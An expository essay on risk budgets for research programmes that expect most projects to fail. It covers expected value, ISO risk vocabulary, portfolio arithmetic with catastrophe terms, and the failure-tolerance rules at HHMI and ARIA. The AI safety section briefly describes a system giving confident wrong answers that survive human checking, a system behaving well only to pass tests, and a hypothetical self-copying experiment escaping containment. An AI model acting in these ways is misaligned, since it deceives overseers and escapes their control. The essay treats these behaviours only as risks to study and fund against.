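# Risk budgets for safety research programmes in which most projects are expected to fail

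## What a risk budget is and how projects can fail

Some organisations that fund research expect most of their projects to fail. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail", as long as the average result across all possible outcomes was good enough. This policy is reasonable if the rare successes are large enough to outweigh all the failures, and if the failures are of a kind that a success elsewhere can make up for. A funder can check the first condition with arithmetic. The second depends on what the failure did, and in AI safety research a failed project can hurt people who had no part in it.

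### Expected value

The expected value of a project is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Open Philanthropy explained the idea with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. Because 10% of 5,000 is 500, the two grants have the same expected value, and a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. If the second grant had a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths instead, that funder should choose it, despite its 90% chance of failure.

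The comparison depends heavily on the 10% chance of success, which nobody can look up for a real project. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant is worth 250 lives, half as much as the safe one. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 essay, keeps the two grants but leaves out the sentence about 90%. It also says that the organisation suspects its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favour the safer grant, even when the riskier one has a higher estimated value.

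The comparison depends just as much on the assumption that the unlucky outcome does nothing, and so counts as zero. If each failure instead caused 100 deaths on average, the risky grant would be worth 410 lives, and at about 556 deaths per failure its expected value would be zero. An expected value calculation can include negative numbers, but someone has to enter them. Even then, the sum lets a death prevented cancel a death caused, although the person saved and the person killed are different people.

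A funder can rarely list every outcome with its probability. Open Philanthropy proposed a rougher method, which was to ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its aims and how much damage it could do if it turned out to be misguided. Staff would use the damage estimate to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. In the current version, Coefficient Giving also aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. Under this standard, a grant can fail because of its worst case even if its expected value is high.

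### Appetite, tolerance and budget

Risk managers have standard words for these two ways of thinking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first collected them in Guide 73, which it replaced with ISO 31073 in 2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO 31073 unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). In this vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad.

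*Risk appetite* is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take on or keep in pursuit of its goals. For example, a research funder may accept a high risk that a project finds nothing but no risk that it injures somebody.

*Risk tolerance* is the readiness to bear the risk that remains after precautions. This readiness guides decisions only once someone writes it down, so in practice risk tolerance is the limit on a particular kind of loss beyond which the organisation stops or changes course. In the ISO wording, only the organisation has a risk appetite, but tolerance can also belong to an "interested party", which includes anyone the decision can affect. An outsider who gains nothing from an experiment may still have a view on how much danger from it is bearable.

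The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the ISO definition of risk tolerance for its guidance on AI. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising, NIST declines to set a tolerance, on the grounds that acceptable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. It does set one limit, which is that where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk.

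A *risk budget* is the total amount of risk permitted in a portfolio, divided among its projects. The term comes from finance, so ISO 31073 has no entry for it. Fassino and Uberti (2026), in *Some general results on risk budgeting portfolios*, define a risk-budgeting portfolio as one in which each asset contributes a predetermined amount to the total risk. *Risk Budgeting Portfolios from Simulations* (2023) treats the investor's risk appetite as the sum of the amounts budgeted for each asset.

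*Budgeting and Monitoring the Risk of Defined Benefit Pension Funds* (Sharpe, 2001) describes how investment managers decide how much risk the whole portfolio may carry and divide it among the investments to get the highest expected return. The managers then monitor each investment and respond when its risk differs from its share by more than a preset amount.

A risk budget can look quite different from a money budget. Sharpe gives the example of a $100 million fund with about 63% of its money in stocks, 30% in bonds and the rest in cash. He calculates that the stocks account for about 86% of the portfolio's risk, measured as the variance of its returns, and the cash for none. Similarly, a cheap experiment can carry most of the danger in a research programme and an expensive one hardly any, so a funder who tracks only spending would not see where the danger lies.

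Sharpe also warns that risks that move together do not simply add up, so no one can judge how much risk an investment contributes by looking at it alone. Research programmes have the same problem when their projects have a shared flaw, meaning a single false assumption or defect that makes several of them fail together.

The analogy with finance does not hold for the worst outcomes. Sharpe observes that the value of a traditional asset cannot fall below zero, so someone who buys shares in a company that collapses loses only the price of the shares. (Investors who borrow or bet on falling prices can lose more, which is partly why trading firms took up risk budgets.) A research project's value can be negative, and the harm it can do is not limited to the amount the funder spends.

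### Harmless, costly and irreversible failure

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers into four kinds by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do damage. In mistakes, a system causes harm without knowing it. In structural risks, harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. In misalignment, a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident wrong answers that survive human checking, although it has the information to recognise that they are wrong. Alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to build systems that pursue the goals their developers intend.

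Projects in this field can fail in ways that differ greatly in what they leave behind. The examples below are hypothetical.

A **harmless failure** achieves nothing and wastes only the money and time spent on it. Suppose a team spends a year on a new method of interpretability (trying to understand an AI system by examining its internal calculations), and the method reveals nothing. The funder has lost a year of salaries and computing time, but nobody else is affected. Failures like this are no argument against the field. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability had not yet delivered the uses they hoped for, such as catching a system that behaves well only to pass its tests, and concluded that it needed more investment in basic science.

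The failure stays harmless only while people recognise it as a failure. If the team found nothing and concludes that there is nothing to find, and a company releases a dangerous system because of that conclusion, the harm is far greater than a wasted year.

A **costly failure** leaves the world worse off, in a way that people can repair. Suppose a team publishes a technique for making AI systems follow instructions more exactly, and companies use it mainly to build stronger systems sooner. Defences now have less time to catch up. More safety work or tighter restrictions on use can still make up for the lost time, but the burden falls largely on people outside the original project. Shah and colleagues name running experiments, creating datasets and training models to score other models' outputs as tasks common to safety research and to research that makes systems more capable, so a safety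 result could end up serving the other purpose. Their list doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the harm outweighs the benefit when it does.

Harmful failures are also hard to spot in a funder's records. The team in the example met its goals, published its paper and perhaps collected many citations. A funder that counts only missed targets as failures would record the project as a success.

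An **irreversible failure** causes harm that no later success can undo. Suppose researchers test whether an AI system can copy itself onto other computers. The barrier containing the test fails, and copies reach machines that nobody can trace. Ending the experiment would not recall those copies. If they do lasting damage, a successful project the following year may prevent the next accident, but it cannot repair the damage already done.

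These labels describe outcomes more than projects. The self-copying test would most likely produce a written result and harm no one, but a funder assessing it beforehand also sees small chances of something worse. Whether a harm is costly or irreversible also depends on whom we consider, since a town can recover from an accident that kills some of its residents. It depends on timing too, because a harm that people could have repaired in ten years may be permanent if AI systems change the world in five.

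An investor's kind of risk budget suits harmless failures well, because they all use the same pool of money and time, and a large success can refill it. For costly failures, the funder would also have to count losses that never appear in its accounts and find out what the people who bear them will tolerate. Irreversible failures seem to call for a limit on their probability rather than an average. Banning them outright would not be workable, because hardly any experiment with a powerful system has exactly zero chance of ending badly. The open questions are how small that chance must be and who decides.

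### Preparing before the evidence exists

For most technologies, engineers learn which risks matter by watching them in use. A company releases a product in stages, monitors it, collects accident reports and adds precautions against the problems that turn up. Shah and colleagues call this "observe and mitigate" and think it is the right way to make most progress on safety, since premature rules can sacrifice benefits without preventing much harm.

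Learning from failures does not work for severe harms, meaning incidents large enough to do significant harm to humanity. A self-driving car crash falls well short of that, because fatal crashes already happen regularly and people learn from each one. With a severe harm, the first failure anyone observes may be the catastrophe itself. One precedent is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation because nobody could sensibly test it.

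Researchers who work on such harms therefore have to prepare before there is clear evidence of the AI capabilities that would cause them. Shah and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*, a term from the first International AI Safety Report. Precautions designed on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and research on future problems may produce safeguards that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. But if researchers wait for conclusive evidence, it may arrive too late.

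They work now on the risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and defer the more speculative ones until more is known. This assumes that AI will not make large sudden jumps in capability relative to the computing power and effort that go into it. If the assumption is wrong, some of the deferred risks will arrive before anyone has worked on them.

Governments face the dilemma too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, warns that acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. It adds that some risks have already caused documented harms while others remain uncertain, so the dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others.

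The evidence dilemma strengthens the case for tolerating harmless failure. If nobody can tell in advance which dangers will materialise, much of the preparation will be for dangers that never do, and a funder that insists on a high success rate will end up with projects that address only problems that are already obvious. The dilemma does not similarly support tolerating other kinds of failure, because the same uncertainty makes it hard to predict which projects will do damage, and a funder cannot keep to a limit on harm that it cannot estimate.

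Successful projects also warrant some caution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that critical research remains to be done, but does not claim that scientific progress is sufficient for managing the risks, or even that it is the main bottleneck. It also says that better tools do little by themselves to make anyone adopt them. A safety method that works but goes unused has not prevented any harm yet, so a funder who weighs its full theoretical value against a real injury elsewhere overstates the benefit.

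Three questions help in judging any programme that expects many of its projects to fail:

- **Which losses did it allow?** An organisation that says it welcomes failure may mean wasted money, missed deadlines, or danger to people, and these are very different permissions.
- **Which losses did it forbid?** A limit is worth most when someone has written it down before the work starts, in terms that allow an outsider to tell whether the programme has crossed it.
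- **Who could stop the work?** ISO 31073 has a term, "risk owner", for the person or body with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. Shah and colleagues write that deciding how grave a harm must be to count as severe is a matter for society, guided by its collective tolerance of risk, and not for Google DeepMind. The people running an experiment are nonetheless usually the first who could halt it, and they are often the ones with the most to lose by doing so.

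## The arithmetic of funding many projects that will probably fail

Suppose a funder backs 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of success. It should expect about 18 to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. This is the basic case for hits-based giving, the approach Open Philanthropy described in 2016. The 88% figure depends on the projects failing independently of one another, and the case as a whole depends on failures being harmless. If either condition is not met, fewer projects are worth funding, and sometimes none are.

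### The chance of at least one success

Call the chance that one project succeeds p and the number of projects n. Each project fails with probability 1 − p. If the projects are independent, so that knowing one result would not change the odds for the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 20, the chance that everything fails is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which leaves 88%.

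Each extra project adds less to the chance of at least one success than the one before. If each project independently has a 10% chance of success, the first adds 10 percentage points. The second adds 9, because there is a 10% chance that the first succeeds anyway. The 21st adds 1.2. In general, if each project succeeds with probability p, adding one more project to n others raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the new project succeeds and all the others fail.

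To know when to stop, the funder also needs a value for success, V, and a cost per project, c. If successes after the first add no value, the next project is worth funding as long as Vp(1 − p)ⁿ is greater than c. If a success is worth 100 times the cost of a project (V = 100 and c = 1), the funder should back 22 projects. The 22nd has an expected benefit of 1.09, and a 23rd would have 0.98.

Less promising projects can justify more attempts. With the same V and c, the funder should back 32 projects if each has a 5% chance and 35 if each has a 2% chance. At 1%, the expected benefit of even the first project only equals its cost, so there is no reason to start. In more detailed calculations, the economist F. M. Scherer also found that it is worth supporting more approaches when success would bring larger benefits and when any single approach is less likely to work (*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*,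 2011). Below a certain level of benefits, none of his strategies made a profit.

### When only the best result counts

The assumption that a second success adds nothing has a long history in the economics of research. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two teams working on the same problem and counts only the better result as a benefit to society. People can use knowledge repeatedly without wearing it out, so discovering it again has no value. The model leaves out the value of independently confirming a finding. In a financial portfolio, by contrast, every share that rises adds to the total.

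The same reasoning applies when successes vary in size. Suppose the benefits of grants in a field follow an exponential distribution with an average of v, so that small benefits are common and large ones rare. If only the best grant in each field counts, the expected benefit of n grants in a field is v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), so the tenth grant adds a tenth as much as the first. A funder with 30 grants to divide among three fields with averages of 3, 2 and 1 should give them about 15, 10 and 5, because another grant would then add roughly the same amount in each. If every result counted in full, all 30 grants should go to the field with an average of 3.

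Counting only the best result understates the value of a set of projects when the successes serve different purposes. Scherer points out that customers have different tastes, so several successful products can be worth more than one. Similarly, two AI safeguards that catch different faults may both be worth having, so a funder looking for safeguards could reasonably back more projects than the formula implies.

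### The effect of a shared flaw

Suppose that 20 projects rely on a single assumption about how AI systems work, and that there is a 30% chance the assumption is false. Each project still has a 10% chance of success overall, so its chance when the assumption is true must be 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The chance of at least one success is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.1/0.7)²⁰] ≈ 67%.

| Projects funded | Chance of a success if independent | Chance with the shared flaw |
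|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% |
| 40 | 99% | just under 70% |

No number of projects can raise the figure above 70%. A funder who assessed each proposal separately would not notice the problem, because every project has a 10% chance in both columns.

With V = 100 and c = 1, the shared flaw reduces the number of projects worth funding from 22 to 15. For a funder who already has the 20 flawed projects, another of the same kind adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A project with the same 10% chance that does not rely on the doubtful assumption adds 3.3 points. Even an unrelated project with a 2% chance adds slightly more than another flawed one. If several alignment methods depend on one assumption, a weak-looking proposal that avoids it could therefore be the better one to fund.

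Competition among researchers will not necessarily produce this variety. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, when a team chooses a more unusual approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the team fails. Society benefits from this but the team does not, so both teams choose projects that are too similar. The result is theoretical and assumes that the winner takes the whole reward, but it suggests that a funder that just picks the best proposals from each competition may get less variety than it needs.

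Dependence between projects can help, too. Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research there is sometimes only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If exactly one of ten equally likely approaches works, funding all ten guarantees a success. Ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance, would have only about a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

### Adding harm to the sum

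So far, a failure has cost the funder only c. Now suppose that each project also has a small chance q of causing a catastrophe that does damage H. The chance that at least one of n projects causes it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the expected value of the whole portfolio is

V[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] − cn − H[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

Comparing this value for n projects and for n + 1 gives a rule for when to stop. The funder should add another project only while

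Vp(1 − p)ⁿ > c + Hq(1 − q)ⁿ.

The left side shrinks quickly because successes overlap. After 16 projects with a 10% chance of success each, a 17th adds less than a fifth of the expected benefit of the first. The expected harm from each new project hardly shrinks. If q is 0.001, the 17th project adds 98% as much expected harm as the first, so for practical purposes the expected harms simply add up.

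Take V = 100, c = 1 and p = 0.1 as before, and let H = 1,000, so that a catastrophe does ten times as much damage as a success does good.

| Chance of catastrophe per project | Projects worth funding | Chance of a success | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 90% | 0 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 81% | 1.6% | 50 |
| 0.01 | none | – | – | 0 |

In the last row, the first project has an expected benefit of 10 but costs 1 and adds 10 in expected harm. A funder who wrongly believed the projects were harmless and funded 22 of them would have an expected loss of about 130. The first project breaks even at q = 0.009.

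This sensitivity is a serious practical problem because a danger of 1 in 1,000 is hard to tell from one of 1 in 100. A series of 50 similar experiments has a 95% chance of finishing without an accident if the danger in each is 1 in 1,000, and a 61% chance if it is 1 in 100. An accident-free series is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, yet the choice between funding 16 projects and funding none depends on that figure.

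The rule makes several other simplifications:

- **The catastrophe happens only once.** If each accident instead harmed different people, every project would add Hq in full. The answers in the table would be the same. The assumption matters more when q is larger than p. The rule can then reject the first project but approve the sixth, on the grounds that the catastrophe has probably happened already. Nobody should follow it in that case.
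- **Accidents are independent and leave successes intact.** In reality, one accident might lead a government to close the whole programme, and the funder would lose its successes as well.
- **Projects run at the same time and teach the funder nothing on the way.**
- **V and H are in the same units.** A large enough success can therefore pay for any amount of harm, even an irreversible one.

### Dividing a limit on harm among projects

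A funder can limit the probability of harm instead of putting a price on it, as engineers do when they plan routes for vehicles. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for a small automated aircraft that must reach its destination on time while avoiding a storm and a no-fly zone. In one example, the chance of failing to complete the planned stages of the trip must be under 1%, and the chance of entering a forbidden area must be under 0.0001%. Because the limits are separate, a faster journey cannot compensate for a greater risk of hitting the storm.

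Many other planning methods attach a large penalty to an accident, much as H does. Ono and colleagues object that a penalty cannot guarantee any particular limit on the probability of an accident. In the research example, if q is 0.001 and the value of a success rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of projects recommended under the expected value rule rises from 16 to 60, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1.6% to 5.8%. A funder with a 1% cap would stop at 10 projects in both cases.

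When the dangers differ, the funder has to divide the cap among the projects. The usual tool is Boole's inequality, a result in probability theory which states that the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), a paper on automatic control, uses it to turn one overall limit into many individual ones. If Q is the cap, the funder must keep

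q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q.

A 1% cap could give 20 projects 0.05% each, or give one dangerous experiment 0.5% and divide the rest among 19 safer ones.

This method works even if the projects share a flaw, but it can be too cautious. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) explains that the sum counts overlapping events more than once. For 20 independent projects at 0.05% each, the true chance of an accident is 0.995%, close to the sum of 1%. If all 20 rely on one containment system and would fail together, the true chance is only 0.05%. However, that failure would cause 20 accidents at once, and a limit on the probability of any accident does not reflect its size.

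Equal shares are usually wasteful, so Ono and colleagues let the shares vary. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a related problem, in which a machine digs gold from several mines and may break down permanently after each one. The best order ranks the mines by gold per unit of breakdown probability, highest first. By the same measure, a project with an expected benefit of 2 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster ranks above one with a benefit of 10 and a 1-in-1,000 chance. This ranking helps a funder allocate a risk budget but not decide how large it should be, because a breakdown in Weitzman's problem stops the digging without injuring anyone.

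Financial risk budgets work differently because the assets' contributions add up exactly to the portfolio's risk, as *Asset and Factor Risk Budgeting* (2023) explains. *Continuous-Time Risk Contribution of the Terminal Variance* (2020) calculates each contribution from the size of the holding and the rate at which total risk rises as the holding grows. Managers can set each asset's share of the risk without estimating expected returns. One common choice, called risk parity, makes all contributions equal.

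Diversification reduces the total in a budget for financial risk much more than in a budget for catastrophic risk. Suppose two independent investments each have a standard deviation (a measure of how far returns typically stray from their average) of $10 million. Their combined standard deviation is about $14 million, so each contributes only $7 million. *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework* cites a proposed axiom that an asset's contribution should never exceed its risk on its own. If two independent experiments each have a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.1999%, barely below the 0.2% sum. The reduction is so small because a safe experiment can't offset an accident in another, as a gain on one investment can offset a loss on another.

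Repeated risk budgets add up in the same way. A programme that uses its full 1% allowance every year has about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years. Five funders, each with a 1% cap, could together create a risk close to 5%.

### One after another, or all at once

A funder can run several approaches at once, which is parallel research, or try one and move to the next only if it fails, which is sequential research. With up to 20 independent approaches at 10% each, both methods have an 88% chance of success. The parallel funder pays for all 20. The sequential funder stops at the first success and pays for an average of

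[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p ≈ 8.8 approaches.

Stopping early also reduces the danger. If each approach has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, running all 20 carries a total risk of about 2%, while trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success carries about 0.9%.

The disadvantage of running projects in sequence is delay. If each approach takes a year, a success arrives on average about six years later than it would in parallel. Using the earlier costs, and ignoring harm, running everything at once is worthwhile if each year of delay costs more than about 2, or twice the price of a project. With H = 1,000 and q = 0.001, the threshold rises to about 4. Urgency can easily justify running everything at once, for example when people are dying in a pandemic while waiting for a vaccine, but doing so increases the risk of harm as well as the spending.

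Parallel research also removes the chance to learn between attempts, because all 20 projects have started before any of them could reveal a shared flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is 30%, as in the earlier example, a sequential funder who sees ten failures in a row should raise it to about 67%. That cuts the next project's chance of success from 10% to under 5%. With V = 100 and the same small danger of catastrophe, the funder should give up after 18 failures. This is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance for ending the programme.

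Even so, running several attempts in parallel is sometimes both faster and cheaper than making a single attempt. The economist Richard Nelson showed this in 1961 with an example, retold by Scherer, about an imaginary fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The developer finishes a good design if any prototype reveals one.

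| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs because it often keeps the developer from finishing a poor design. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made building three prototypes in parallel the best choice. Scherer objects that Nelson never considered building them in sequence, the cheapest option. On these figures, building in sequence is better if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

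Many programmes could combine the two methods. A funder with 20 approaches could run ten and start the other ten only if the first ten all failed. It would fund 13.5 approaches on average, and the search would take at most two years. In Scherer's calculations for approaches with a 1% chance of success, spreading the work over two periods was substantially more profitable than doing it all in one, but a third or fourth period added little. His calculations left out learning from failures, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

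The order of attempts matters as well. Weitzman gives an example with two technologies that would do the same job. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. But a developer who can try both should start with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The developer then pays for alpha only if omega fails.

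Weitzman's general rule gives each option a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would make a searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the option. The searcher tries the option with the highest price first and stops once the best result so far exceeds every remaining price. The price depends on how good the good outcomes are but not on how the bad ones are distributed, which is why long shots do well. Leaving out the bad outcomes makes sense if the searcher can discard them, but not if they injure someone. Weitzman allows for an accident that ends the search and cancels its rewards, but damage to outsiders would have to be added as an extra cost. With H = 1,000 and q = 0.01, that cost would be high enough to rule out the 10% projects.

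Weitzman's basic rule also assumes that results are independent. Where they are related, he thought it plausible that searchers should first try the option most closely correlated with the rest, because they would learn the most from it. Similarity to other projects, which weakens a portfolio run in parallel, can therefore make a project a good one to try first when projects are run in sequence. Weitzman doubted that this idea would yield a simple general rule, though *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that reservation prices remain optimal for many forms of learning.

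### Whether a funder indifferent to variance should diversify

Investors diversify largely to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, and many will accept a lower average return in exchange. A funder trying to minimise the chance of an AI catastrophe has no obvious reason to do the same. If one line of research offers the largest expected reduction in that chance, perhaps all the money should go to it, even if its results are highly variable.

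A funder has reason to diversify research even without the dislike of variance that financial advice assumes. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of success. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 10%. If they are independent, it is 19%. The expected number of successes is 0.2 either way, but when the projects always succeed together, one of the two successes is a useless duplicate. Dasgupta and Maskin assume in most of their analysis that society is indifferent to risk, and they still find that less correlated projects are better, other things being equal. Diminishing returns also favour diversifying, because after the first few million dollars, the best line of research may no longer be the best use of the next dollar.

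Keeping several approaches going can also give a manager better information for the eventual choice, as Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) point out in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*. The atomic bomb project shows how unreliable an early choice can be. According to Scherer, US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material, and the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

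A stronger argument for concentration is that some work is useful only when complete. Half of a method for controlling an AI system may give no protection at all. Suppose a fully funded project has a 50% chance of success, and the alternative is to split the money equally between two independent projects. Splitting is better only if each half-funded project has more than about a 29% chance of success. If halving the budget cuts that chance to 10%, the pair has a 19% chance of producing at least one success, so backing one project is better. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is preferable when increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

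Which argument is stronger depends on how quickly a project's prospects improve with money, but funders can often avoid choosing at the start. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when the goal is a large advance, the best approach is uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. In his aircraft example, the developer builds several prototypes but completes only one design. This is a form of staged commitment, in which the funder releases money in steps, depending on earlier results. It suits AI safety research if a small study can show whether a method deserves full funding. It is less helpful if a method's value becomes clear only at full scale, or if the early study is itself dangerous.

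A funder who cares only about the probability of catastrophe must also count the catastrophes its own projects might cause. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a successful method would halve it. A project with a 10% chance of producing that method lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points on average, so it helps only if its own chance of causing one is below 0.5%. By the 21st such project, an earlier one has probably already produced the method, so the acceptable chance falls to about 0.06%.

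## Howard Hughes Medical Institute and ARIA: funders that permit failure by rule

A funder willing to back 20 projects that will mostly fail still needs researchers to propose them, and a scientist whose next grant depends on this year's results has good reason to propose something safer. Some funders therefore write tolerance of failure into their rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, includes it in the terms it offers scientists, while an Act of Parliament provides for it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

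### Why early failure should go unpunished

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how an employer should reward someone who can either use a familiar method or try a new one that is probably worse but might be better. Besides producing a result, trying the new method shows the researcher whether to keep using it or go back to the old one.

For example, suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one has a 35% chance of working every time and otherwise never works. Over two years, a researcher who sticks to the familiar method can expect one success. A researcher who tries the new method first, and gives it up if it fails, can expect

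0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes.

The employer should want the researcher to experiment. But if the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first year, a researcher who starts with the new method averages only 0.7 successes, compared with 0.75 for one who starts with the familiar method. A researcher who earns a bonus for each success will therefore start with the familiar method.

In Manso's model, the best scheme for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-run success. An early success is more likely to come from the familiar method, so a bonus for early success pushes people towards that method. The later reward is necessary because someone who did no work would also fail early. Manso adds that researchers need job security, and timely feedback so that they know when to abandon the new method. This kind of tolerance therefore protects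 researchers while still allowing failing projects to end.

### Testing the theory on biologists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for this effect among life scientists. HHMI appoints investigators for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and investigators it drops get two more years of reduced funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects, with shorter review cycles, results promised in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal.

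HHMI selects scientists who are already outstanding rather than assigning funding at random, so the average NIH grantee would make a poor comparison. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards from private foundations. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed over time, which removes any constant difference in ability.

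The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. Their papers' keywords suggested that they had also moved into newer subjects.

The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first looks, because total output rose by about the same proportion, leaving flops at roughly the same share of papers as before. Azoulay and colleagues take the increase as a sign that investigators were taking more risks, since an institute that had simply picked rising stars should see fewer bad papers. The share of top papers rose by about 40%, which fits their theory, but a laboratory that grew larger and improved its best work might show much the same pattern.

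Selection could also explain part of the result. The weighting can only balance characteristics that appear in the data, such as publications and earlier grants. HHMI's reviewers may have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work and whose output would have grown faster even on NIH grants. Comparing changes over time doesn't correct for this. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and generous funding. The study is good evidence that the whole package helps elite scientists, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from tolerating failure, or whether the same terms would work for less accomplished scientists.

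### ARIA's permission to fail

A private philanthropy such as Coefficient Giving can decide for itself to tolerate failure. ARIA spends public money, and Parliament gave it legal permission to risk failure. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, in force since January 2023, allows ARIA to give particular weight to the potential for significant benefits from research that "carries a high risk of failure". The section does not oblige ARIA to take any particular risk, although the agency's leaders often call it a mandate.

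The explanatory notes to the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* show that the government had a harmless kind of failure in mind. A goal might prove technologically impossible, but scientists pursuing it might come across another promising technology.

ARIA does no research itself. It hires programme directors, who each identify a neglected area, publish a programme plan and revise it after criticism from other researchers. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee how ARIA approves these plans (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). The agency asks whether success could be transformative, whether anyone else is already funding the work, whether the target is clear, and whether the design handles regulation, governance and ethics responsibly.

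Members of the committee wanted to know how ARIA would stop a project. Their chair, Baroness Brown, asked whether a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI computing by a factor of 1,000 would keep funding a project that looked likely to reach only 100. Gur replied that the programme director had chosen 1,000 because it was large enough to make the industry reconsider its investments. If that was still true and the project had no way to reach 1,000, ARIA would probably end or redirect it. The programme director would decide.

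The target is therefore more a guide to judgement than a stopping rule, since the director can also reconsider whether it was right. This flexibility helps when research turns up something unexpected, but it means the person who designed the programme also decides whether it has failed.

ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, told the committee that he would be comfortable if all but one of the early programmes missed their objectives. He also warned that an agency like ARIA might be tempted to disguise its failures or look for quick wins.

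Parliament will find it hard to tell whether ARIA is choosing well. ARIA had seven programmes when Clifford said he would be surprised if more than one succeeded. If each had an independent one-in-seven chance of success, the probability that all seven would fail was 34%. If ARIA had chosen badly and each had only a 5% chance, that probability was 70%, only about twice as high. Clifford added that ARIA may stop funding the computing programme before anybody knows how large the improvement is.

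ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) records a clean opinion from its external auditors, but an audit of accounts covers how an agency recorded and spent its money, not whether its scientific bets were wise. Several of ARIA's own performance measures track activity, such as the number of new programmes for which it launched calls (eight, against a target of seven) and the speed of its quarterly reporting. It has now introduced a yearly evaluation of each programme, which could be more informative if the evaluators are willing to call something a failure.

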